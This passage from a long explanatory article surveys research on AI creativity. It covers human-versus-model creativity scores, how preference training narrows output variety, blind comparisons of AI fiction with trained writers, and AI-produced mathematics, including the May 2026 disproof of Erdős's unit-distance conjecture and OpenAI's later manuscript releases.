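Blending was hardest for both groups. Models usually failed at the abstract description, which had to fit both things being blended. Once they had a valid description, they produced a coherent concept 97.1% of the time.

The overall score also counts surprise and originality. People got 13.7% of the maximum, compared with 17.4% for phi-4, the weakest model, and 55.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest. But people beat two models on individual tasks, outscoring Kimi K2 on analogies and phi-4 on blends.

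Usefulness has a large effect on these scores because an invalid answer also gets zero for surprise and originality, as does an item that a person skipped. We can undo this by dividing each originality score by the share of valid answers. For analogies, this gives about 46% of the maximum for people (15.0/32.9) and 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 (39.3/86.7), the best model on that task. So when people found a valid analogy, it was about as original as the model's. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured each group's originality against its own pool of answers. The strict format may also have lowered people's scores, since finding two chains of facts with matching relationships is difficult in an online survey.

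Language models did the judging, with Claude Haiku 4.5 checking the facts and a panel of three models assessing the inventions and blends. To check the panel, one of the researchers rated 60 analogies and blends without seeing its verdicts. The researcher agreed with the panel's majority on 66% of the judgements, and on 75% of those where the panel was unanimous. This agreement is modest, because most of the questions had only two possible answers. The order of the models stayed almost the same when the ranking used only unanimous verdicts, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores. The researcher didn't check associations, where the models' lead over people is largest.

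Schapiro and colleagues also counted how often models repeated each other. Of the 2,070 inventions, 19.9% shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. Given opera and documentary film, Claude Fable 5.1 invented the "testimony opera" and Gemini 3.7 Flash the "docu-opera". Both use archival footage and take their melodies from recorded speech. Among blends, 37.3% were repeats, compared with only 2.6% of analogies. Repeats were more than twice as common between models from the same company as between models from different companies.

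There is no equivalent figure for people, and 35 people might also repeat ideas when asked to combine opera with documentary film. But people more often used everyday objects and feelings, such as rocks and happiness, while models named scientists and cities. A group of people and models might therefore produce more varied ideas than either would alone.

### How training can narrow the range

Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may resemble each other because they share training data or were trained on text generated by other models, though the researchers can't confirm this from outside the companies that develop the models. Preference training is another possible explanation, particularly for repetition within one model.

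Suppose that raters, when choosing between two equally good answers, slightly favour the more familiar one. This is called typicality bias. In the usual mathematical model of preference training, the new probability of an answer y is

p′(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is its probability before the training, r(y) is the reward inferred from the raters' choices, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model near its starting point. If familiarity adds α ln p(y) to the reward, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the result is

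p′(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a model compares time to a river 60% of the time, to a thief 30% and to a glacier 10%. If α equals β, the training squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. The glacier metaphor becomes rare, although no rater thought it was worse.

Some evidence fits this account. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, who found that training on human preferences reduced variety compared with training on example answers alone. Dhingra cites work by Padmakumar and He in which essays people wrote with a preference-trained model were less varied than those written with a base model, which had only learned to predict text. Neither result separates the effect of typicality bias from the training's other effects. Davey and colleagues found that a model's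 answers tended to be more uniform, relative to people's, in languages it could translate into well, so some loss of variety may come with competence.

### How far prompting helps

If training only makes unusual answers less probable, a better prompt might bring them back. In a method called verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. Schaeffer and colleagues cite it among earlier prompting methods that increased measured variety. They also tested five rewordings of their own, including one that described the model as a poet known for startling imagery.

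All five rewordings spread the embeddings over more dimensions, with the effective number rising from 43.7 to 120.2 for the poet prompt. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a rise that could be due to chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The rewordings clearly made the texts more varied, but it is less certain that they produced more ideas. Nobody rated whether the metaphors were still good.

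In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried 25 prompts on five models. Most of the prompts were based on established creativity methods such as brainstorming. Simple prompting strategies could make ideas more original, but different models' ideas still resembled one another. Both can be true because a prompt can move every model from the obvious answer to the same less obvious one.

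Dong and Yakura (2026), in the preprint *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, went further and tried to imitate a whole group of writers. They had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors, then gave three models personas matching each participant's age, education, first language and other details. The most varied simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only 75.3% of the variety of people writing without AI. Raising the temperature increased variety up to a limit. GPT-4o mini exceeded that limit at a temperature of 2, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

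### When people create with AI

Wenger and Kenett describe a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who used GPT-4 produced more creative stories than people who worked alone, but the GPT-4 users' stories were more similar to one another.

Dong and Yakura tested whether AI's effect on the variety of people's ideas depends on how they use it. Some participants wrote without AI, some received metaphors from it, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. They measured how close each metaphor's embedding was to the average of the others in its group, so a higher figure means less variety. The figure was 0.036 higher when the AI supplied the metaphors than when people wrote without it. When people thought of their own metaphors and used AI to explain them, it was only 0.007 higher, which could easily be chance. The explanations in that group did become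 more alike, so the AI still affected style.

Among people who wrote alone, non-native speakers produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers did (0.398 against 0.421, where lower means more varied). With AI ideas, the scores were 0.451 and 0.457, respectively, too close to distinguish. The change in the gap between the groups wasn't statistically significant, so these results don't establish that AI erased the non-native speakers' advantage.

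Writers still have a reason to accept the AI's ideas. A separate panel of 351 people, who didn't know which metaphors involved AI, generally gave higher creativity ratings to writers who had received AI ideas. Letting people work in their first language may preserve more of the variety. Of the 228 non-native English speakers who used AI, 84 chose to do so, and the AI translated their answers into English. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of the non-native speakers who worked in English, but the comparison was exploratory, and people who choose their own language may differ in other ways.

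## How does AI fiction compare with the work of skilled writers?

Short passages of AI fiction can match the work of trained writers, at least when the model has been trained further on one author's books. Expert readers slightly preferred such passages to imitations by trained writers, but they clearly preferred the human imitations to passages by ordinary 2024 chatbots. There is less evidence on whole stories and novels, and recent models still handle plot and character differently from people.

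### Ratings, model judges and labels

Researchers judge fiction in three main ways. Trained writers can rate each text against set criteria, another language model can do the rating, or readers can compare two texts without knowing who wrote them.

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues tried the first two. Eight writing experts helped them devise 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Professionals wrote 12 of them, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the rest. The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30% for Claude's and 9% for ChatGPT's. This fits the 13-task study by Sun and colleagues, in which models from the same year did worst at creative writing.

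Experts give reasons for their ratings, but they are expensive to hire, so samples stay small, and they may value things that other readers don't. Using models as judges is much cheaper, but in *Art or Artifice?* the verdicts of three models had almost no correlation with those of the experts.

A model might also favour writing that resembles its own. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used very short stories to test a related concern, that post-training makes models prefer predictable writing. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but hardly increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. In the main test, each model judged only stories from a different model family, so the result doesn't show whether models favour their own stories.

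Blind comparison also removes bias that comes from knowing who wrote a text. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 AI models compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with versions by GPT-4. The labels identifying each text as human or AI were sometimes correct, sometimes swapped and sometimes absent. Both people and models favoured text labelled as human.

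Readers don't always rate a story lower when they're told AI wrote it. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 Americans one of two stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each about 200 words long. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with a human byline, 4.52 with an AI byline and 4.37 with no byline. These differences could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest bias. The byline did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically estimated 148 minutes with a human byline and 6 minutes with an AI byline.

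### Trained writers against prompted and further-trained models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a large blind comparison of human and AI imitations of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts programmes at American universities. For each passage of up to 450 words, the writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

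The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to write the passage from its summary. They left the passages that the human writers had to imitate out of the training data.

The 28 writers also judged the passages, along with 516 college-educated readers, but no writer judged their own work. The judges chose the better-written passage in each pair and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style.

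| Judges and question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The figures for fine-tuned AI come directly from the paper. For prompted AI, the paper reports overall results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Where it gives both kinds of figure, the odds ratio is close to the square of the ordinary odds:

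OR ≈ (p/(1 − p))²

The odds ratio is approximately (p/(1 − p))², where p is the share of choices that went to the AI. A share of 58% gives (0.58/0.42)² ≈ 1.91, close to the reported 1.87. By the same formula, the trained writers' odds ratio of 0.13 for prompted text means that they chose the AI about 27% of the time. The paper describes this as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, but the trained writers chose human writing less than three times as often as AI writing.

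*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the same passages by majority vote. The experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs when the AI was only prompted, but preferred the AI text in 62.2% of pairs after fine-tuning. A majority vote exaggerates a lead. If three independent judges each have a 73.5% chance of picking the human passage, the majority will pick it about 83% of the time. The two papers' results therefore agree, but the second isn't independent confirmation of the first because it uses the same passages.

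The judges' explanations show that experts and other readers judged "quality" partly by different criteria, which helps explain the gap between them. Lay judges often praised writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the imagery and how a character's motives came across.

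Fine-tuning may have improved the experts' opinion of AI writing by removing habits that made it recognizable. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the experts were less likely to choose those with higher detection scores. They may have disliked the clichés, or they may have marked down passages they suspected were AI-written, which hiding the author's name doesn't prevent.

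The experts' preference for the quality of fine-tuned text is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%. The comparison used just 30 AI passages, one per author, each paired with three human ones. The human writers were imitating someone else, so we don't know how the AI would have compared with their best work in their own voices, or with the famous authors themselves. The summaries also supplied the events, so nobody had to invent a plot, and in Boden's terms the study tested the exploration of an existing style.

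A *New York Times* quiz gave a similar result. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and that 54% preferred the AI text. But the AI had also chosen the human passages used for comparison, according to the quiz text quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026). The blogger thought some of those passages weren't especially good.

### Searching the web for the same words

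A reader can enjoy a phrase without knowing that it already exists somewhere online. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, introduced the Creativity Index to measure how much of a text one could assemble from existing web passages. They first set a minimum passage length of L words. A word counts as unique if no passage of at least L words that includes it appears in a collection of 900 million web documents. The share of unique words is called uniq(x, L), where x is the text, and the index adds up these shares:

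Creativity Index = Σ uniq(x, L), summed over a range of values of L

Take the 12-word sentence "The moon hung over the harbour like a lamp someone had forgotten". Suppose its longest matches on the web are "the moon hung over the harbour" and "a lamp someone had forgotten".

| Minimum length L | Unique words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "like" | 1/12 ≈ 0.08 |
| 6 | "like a lamp someone had forgotten" | 6/12 = 0.50 |
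| 7 | all twelve | 12/12 = 1.00 |

Over these three lengths, the sentence scores about 1.58 out of 3. To find the matches, the program extends a passage word by word until it no longer appears in the collection. It then drops the first word and continues from the same end point, because any part of a matching passage must also match. A second version of the index also counts close paraphrases.

Measured by exact matches, professional human writing scored 52.2% higher than the models' text for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches. The models included ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, which are now old. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no clear difference, while training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by an average of 30.1%. Scores also varied widely between human works. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, a bigger gap than the one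 between people and models in poetry.

GPT-4 had learned from newer and partly private data, so the researchers compared its writing with text generated by three other models instead of text from the web. People scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4 on this version. This is evidence that GPT-4 writes more like other models than people do, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4 borrows from human writers.

The index can't detect a borrowed plot. A model could retell *Romeo and Juliet* as a story about two rival food trucks, reword every sentence and get a high score. A list of random words could also score well, as it could on the DAT. A match doesn't prove copying either, because two writers can arrive at the same short phrase independently.

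### Plot, character and phrasing

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) looked at plot and character in stories by much newer models. The researchers had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The human and AI stories averaged about 4,750 words. A language model answered 304 questions about every story, and its answers agreed well with people's on a small sample.

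| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Physical sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

The models tended to describe a tight chest and a cold sweat where a human author might write that a character felt afraid. Human authors also used more flashbacks and other jumps in time. The five models wrote more like one another than like people, though each had its quirks. For example, events escalated least in Claude's stories, and GPT-5.4 often used gossip to move the plot along.

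These differences are not necessarily faults. Many good stories have a simple plot or a narrator who explains the theme. The comparison may also exaggerate some of the gaps, because the models worked from a short premise extracted from a finished story, while the human authors were free to develop their own.

Some of AI's best-known habits of phrasing have faded. Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses significantly fewer em dashes, and the fine-tuned passages in the blind study had fewer telltale clichés. But current models have a recognisable style. A program trained on the raw text of the stories distinguished human stories from AI ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.9% on a measure that balances the two kinds of error.

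Habits of plot are harder to edit out of AI fiction than habits of style. The researchers had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple prose and needless explanation in 278 of its own stories. A second program, using only narrative features, still scored 93.9% at telling the edited stories from human ones, compared with 95.5% before the edits.

### Novels

A 450-word passage can't show whether a plot resolves well or a character develops. In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that language models couldn't yet keep a narrative coherent and well plotted over thousands of words without human help, though they expected this to change.

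There are signs that AI systems are getting better at writing long fiction. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) generated stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a system that tracks the state of the story. Earlier methods typically stopped at around 10,000 words. On the benchmarks Wan and Chen used, neither consistency nor writing quality fell noticeably as the stories got longer.

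A consistent story doesn't contradict itself, for instance by having a character who died in chapter three appear alive in chapter nine. Consistency alone doesn't make a story good, since a novel without such errors can still be dull. *Lost in Stories* (2026) provides 2,000 prompts for testing consistency. Because long stories are expensive to generate and check, *ConWriter* (2026) used only 20 cases from that benchmark and had another model, o4-mini, count the errors.

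Long books that may be largely AI-written are already reaching readers. Russell and colleagues report that the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after an analysis flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated. The detector Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and they don't measure how much a person planned or revised a book.

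It is therefore unclear whether readers who prefer AI writing in short passages would also prefer it in a whole novel. They might well dislike a narrator who explains the theme in every chapter, even if they don't mind one who does it once.

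## Have AI systems produced mathematics that experts call original?

AI systems have produced at least one result that experts call original. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Mathematicians who studied the proof called it clever, and one credited the model with original ideas, although most of the tools used in the proof already existed. OpenAI has since announced hundreds more results. Computers have checked many of the proofs, but mathematicians have had little time to judge how original they are.

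Three months before the Erdős result, a student asked Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, whether AI would make mathematicians useless. Hairer replied that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept", according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026).

Hairer was one of the mathematicians who created First Proof, a test of ten questions from their own unpublished research. They chose questions that needed no pictures and had answers of at most five pages. In early trials, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think had one attempt at each question and struggled with many. Hairer was sometimes impressed by how well a model combined known arguments, but the answers tended to explain the easy steps at length and the crux only briefly. OpenAI later tried an internal model on all ten questions,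 and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

Hairer's remarks leave open whether a skilful combination of known arguments can be a new idea. Much of the disagreement about the later results is over this question.

### Solving a problem or finding the solution

Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. The search was useful, but its results weren't original even in Boden's weaker sense of being new to whoever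 produced them.

Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake that Christmas when they posted an AI proof for Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. In January they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the pair had learned to make problems sound easier than they were, because GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that the answer was unknown.

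The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind described a search through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It found four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. An AI solution to a little-known problem is therefore weak evidence of originality until someone has searched the literature.

### Why grids seemed best

The problem that OpenAI's model solved in May is well known. The goal is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. For example, 64 points in an 8-by-8 square grid, with neighbours one unit apart, form 112 such pairs.

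We can get more unit distances from the same 64 points by rescaling the board. A knight's move covers a distance of √5, because 1² + 2² = 5, and 168 pairs of squares are a knight's move apart. If we shrink the board until that distance equals 1, the points give 168 unit distances.

Some longer distances occur in even more directions. A distance of 5, for example, can run straight along a row or go three squares across and four up. On a chessboard many of these steps fall off the edge, but on a larger grid they pay off:

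| Squared distance | Directions from one point | Pairs on an 8 × 8 grid | Pairs on a 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 112 | 19,800 |
| 5 | 8 | 168 | 38,808 |
| 25 | 12 | 128 | 56,248 |
| 65 | 16 | 16 | 72,144 |
| 325 | 24 | 0 | 94,280 |

Erdős showed in 1946 that a square grid of n points has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs separated by the same well-chosen distance, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as the grid grows, because log log n increases without limit, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points can achieve a fixed exponent above 1.

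Mathematicians had good reasons to believe him. They had found no essentially better arrangement in almost 80 years, and had shown that a version of the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. But the best proven upper limit, n^(4/3), dated from 1984 and was far too high to rule out a counterexample. OpenAI (2026) announced a counterexample on 20 May: for some fixed δ above 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances.

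### What number theory contributed

The proof starts by writing each grid point (a, b) as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes can be factored into Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

This explains why a squared distance of 65, or 5 × 13, occurs in so many directions. We multiply one factor of 5 by one factor of 13, and depending on which we choose, we get (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Both are √65 from the origin. Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, but it also makes the distance longer, so we need a larger grid, and the extra points cancel nearly all of the gain.

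OpenAI's model avoided this by replacing the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, called number fields, in which one prime can split into many more factors. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version that needs only one prime, such as 101. In a suitable field, 101 splits into f pairs of factors. There are k + 1 ways to take k factors from each pair, which makes (k + 1)^f combinations. This number grows exponentially with f, without any new primes.

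Each usable combination gives a number of length 1. With Gaussian integers, for example, dividing 2 + i by its mirror image 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Adding such a number to a point in the set gives a point one unit away. Many of these new points fall outside the set, but there are so many numbers of length 1 that enough unit distances remain.

Some combinations don't correspond to a number in the field. In the worst case, this divides the total by r^(2f), where r measures how complicated the field is. The proof therefore needs larger and larger fields in which r stays below a fixed limit. Number theorists already knew how to build these, using towers of fields based on work by Golod and Shafarevich.

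Each number in such a field has f different positions in the plane. The construction keeps the numbers for which all f positions lie within a fixed region, and then plots only one position for each. The result is a set of at most B^f points with at least A^f/2 unit distances, where A and B don't depend on f. If k is large enough, A is larger than B, so

log(2 × pairs) / log(points) ≥ log A / log B > 1

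However large f becomes, the right-hand side stays the same, which gives the fixed exponent above 1 that Erdős thought impossible.

The improvement is small in practical terms. The simplified proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014. Even for n = 10^100 points, n^0.014 is only about 25, and an ordinary grid of ten billion points already has more than 25 unit distances per point. The new guarantee overtakes the grid only for extremely large sets, but the conjecture concerns sets of that size.

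### How people checked and rewrote the proof

OpenAI says it was testing the model, a general-purpose reasoning model without special training for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Sawin, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. They also asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the number theory involved. Litt writes that he soon convinced himself that the solution was correct.

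The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the explanation. Next, nine mathematicians, including Litt and Sawin, wrote the simplified version in Alon and colleagues. The original proof used many primes, delicately balanced against the complexity of the fields. After reading it, Sawin noticed that one prime was enough. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower.

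Other teams translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. One translation ran to 1.2 million lines, compared with 18 pages for the original, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the original could cite. *Beyond the Library* (2026) needed only 14,831 lines because it assumed two established results from the literature. Together with the experts' reading, these checks leave little doubt that the proof is correct.

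### How original was it?

Nearly every tool in the proof has a precedent. Alon and colleagues note that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another problem, and that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers of fields with infinitely many suitable primes. Others had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres. One new idea was to let the fields grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

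Sawin explains why that step was hard to see. If we replace the Gaussian integers with any other fixed field of the right kind and repeat Erdős's argument, we get the same bound, so nothing in the calculation suggests that larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He considered letting them grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts are hard to control and often fail. He also warns that it's always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

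Timothy Gowers proposes judging a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The expert could replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, so he suggests a measure like 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs with the hints. His first hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample. A later hint, which he got from Sawin, is to try a sequence of growing fields while keeping the primes bounded.

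Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short. Guth and Katz's proof of a related result about distances introduced unexpected tools, and he thinks it would need a longer list. He admits he is speculating, and the measure would need further work to account for hints that are short but very surprising. He also says he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

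Litt compares the proof to Dvir's solution of the finite-field Kakeya problem and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two well-known problems that people solved with short, clever arguments. If those proofs are original, it is hard to deny that this one is too merely because it is short or uses known theory. Litt calls it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he finds exciting in itself.

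Arul Shankar goes further and says current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Melanie Matchett Wood is more cautious. She believes the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as they did on the AI proof. She also points out that without the AI proof, nobody had a particular reason to organize such a search.

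The result clearly meets the standard definition of creativity, because it was new and other mathematicians soon found it valuable. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related techniques to disprove another long-standing conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. In Boden's terms, the model combined ideas from distant fields and extended an existing construction. It doesn't seem to have transformed the field with a new concept, and Bloom notes that the proof contains no powerful new geometric tools. Someone who requires a new concept could therefore still share Hairer's doubts after May, but it would be harder to deny that the model produced a new idea.

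### Results since August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, reports results from an internal version of Astra. One result proves that non-sofic groups exist, which settles a central open question in group theory. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebraic objects built from them. People and the model prepared the papers together, and the model translated every argument into Lean. A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

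In September, OpenAI claimed that another unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. In October, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* still called it a proposed solution. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

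The largest release came on 6 October. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes effort had used a large group of agents. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

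The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros have a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that gets thinner higher up the complex plane. The new manuscript claims that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in Roberts' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that the result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

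That praise depends on the proof being right. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported shortly after the release that mathematicians had not yet confirmed the main claims. The panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed them either. The zeta result was also one of the exceptions to the fixed procedure, and people edited the write-up for readability.

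Some errors appeared quickly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements and citations. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs. One day is too short to estimate the error rate, even though OpenAI withdrew only three of the 722 papers.

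### How often the systems succeed

Wood warns that published successes leave out the times when AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) partly addresses this with a fixed set of 68 unsolved problems, which Bloom selected as significant and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that passes a Lean check.

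A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, disproving one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Because the models had to formalise their solutions within the same budget, some of them might have found arguments that they couldn't finish translating into Lean.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and the total rose to five solved problems. Astra solved two of them on every attempt, four out of four and six out of six, but succeeded on two others only once in three attempts. It attempted most of the unsolved problems two to five times each.

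The cost depends heavily on whether we count failed attempts. The successful runs cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. OpenAI put the cost of finding its ten August results at roughly $2,000, but didn't say in its announcement how many other problems it tried.

| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
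| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed budget | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 families of results | about 9% |

These rates don't form a trend, because the methods and the difficulty of the problems differ. The last rate is especially rough because a family of results may not correspond to exactly one problem, OpenAI published only what it considered significant, and some of the proofs may be wrong. Still, the systems evidently fail on most of the open problems they try. People do too, but nobody has given a comparable group of mathematicians the same list and the same amount of time.

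The later results weaken one reason for discounting the May proof. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because a computer could in principle find one by trying many things and getting lucky. Three of Astra's five solutions to Epoch AI's problems were proofs, as were several of OpenAI's ten August results. We don't yet know how many hints these proofs would need. In May, Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

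### Who chooses the problems, and what solutions are for

People chose the lists of problems in all of these tests. Lauren Williams, another of the mathematicians behind First Proof, divides research into finding a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller ones, and solving those. First Proof tested only the solving, because the other parts are much harder to evaluate. Her colleague Mohammed Abouzaid says in The Indian Express that mathematical creativity happens in the preliminary work of identifying the question and deciding how to approach it.

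The May proof partly answers this objection. OpenAI supplied the question, but the model chose the approach, and Shankar observed that most of its recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample that few experts thought existed. Bloom considers that choice one of several reasons why the model found a solution that people had missed. But the model did not come up with a question as fruitful as Erdős's. Gowers guesses that AI systems will become good at formulating definitions, building theories and asking interesting questions before long.

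Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, has described a future of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines work on a problem together. Willison (2026) quotes a June account of Tao's views in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. The unit-distance proof doesn't fit this division well, because the model found the unusual construction and people did much of the work to simplify it and explain why it matters.

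Even a correct and original solution may not give mathematicians what they want from a problem. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Mathematicians work on hard problems partly because doing so can produce new techniques and lead to further questions. Abouzaid notes that they can even find a solution disappointing if it closes off a line of inquiry. Bloom asked whether the May proof had taught us anything new about discrete geometry and answered with a "moderated yes", because it showed that number theory had more to offer there than people had suspected.

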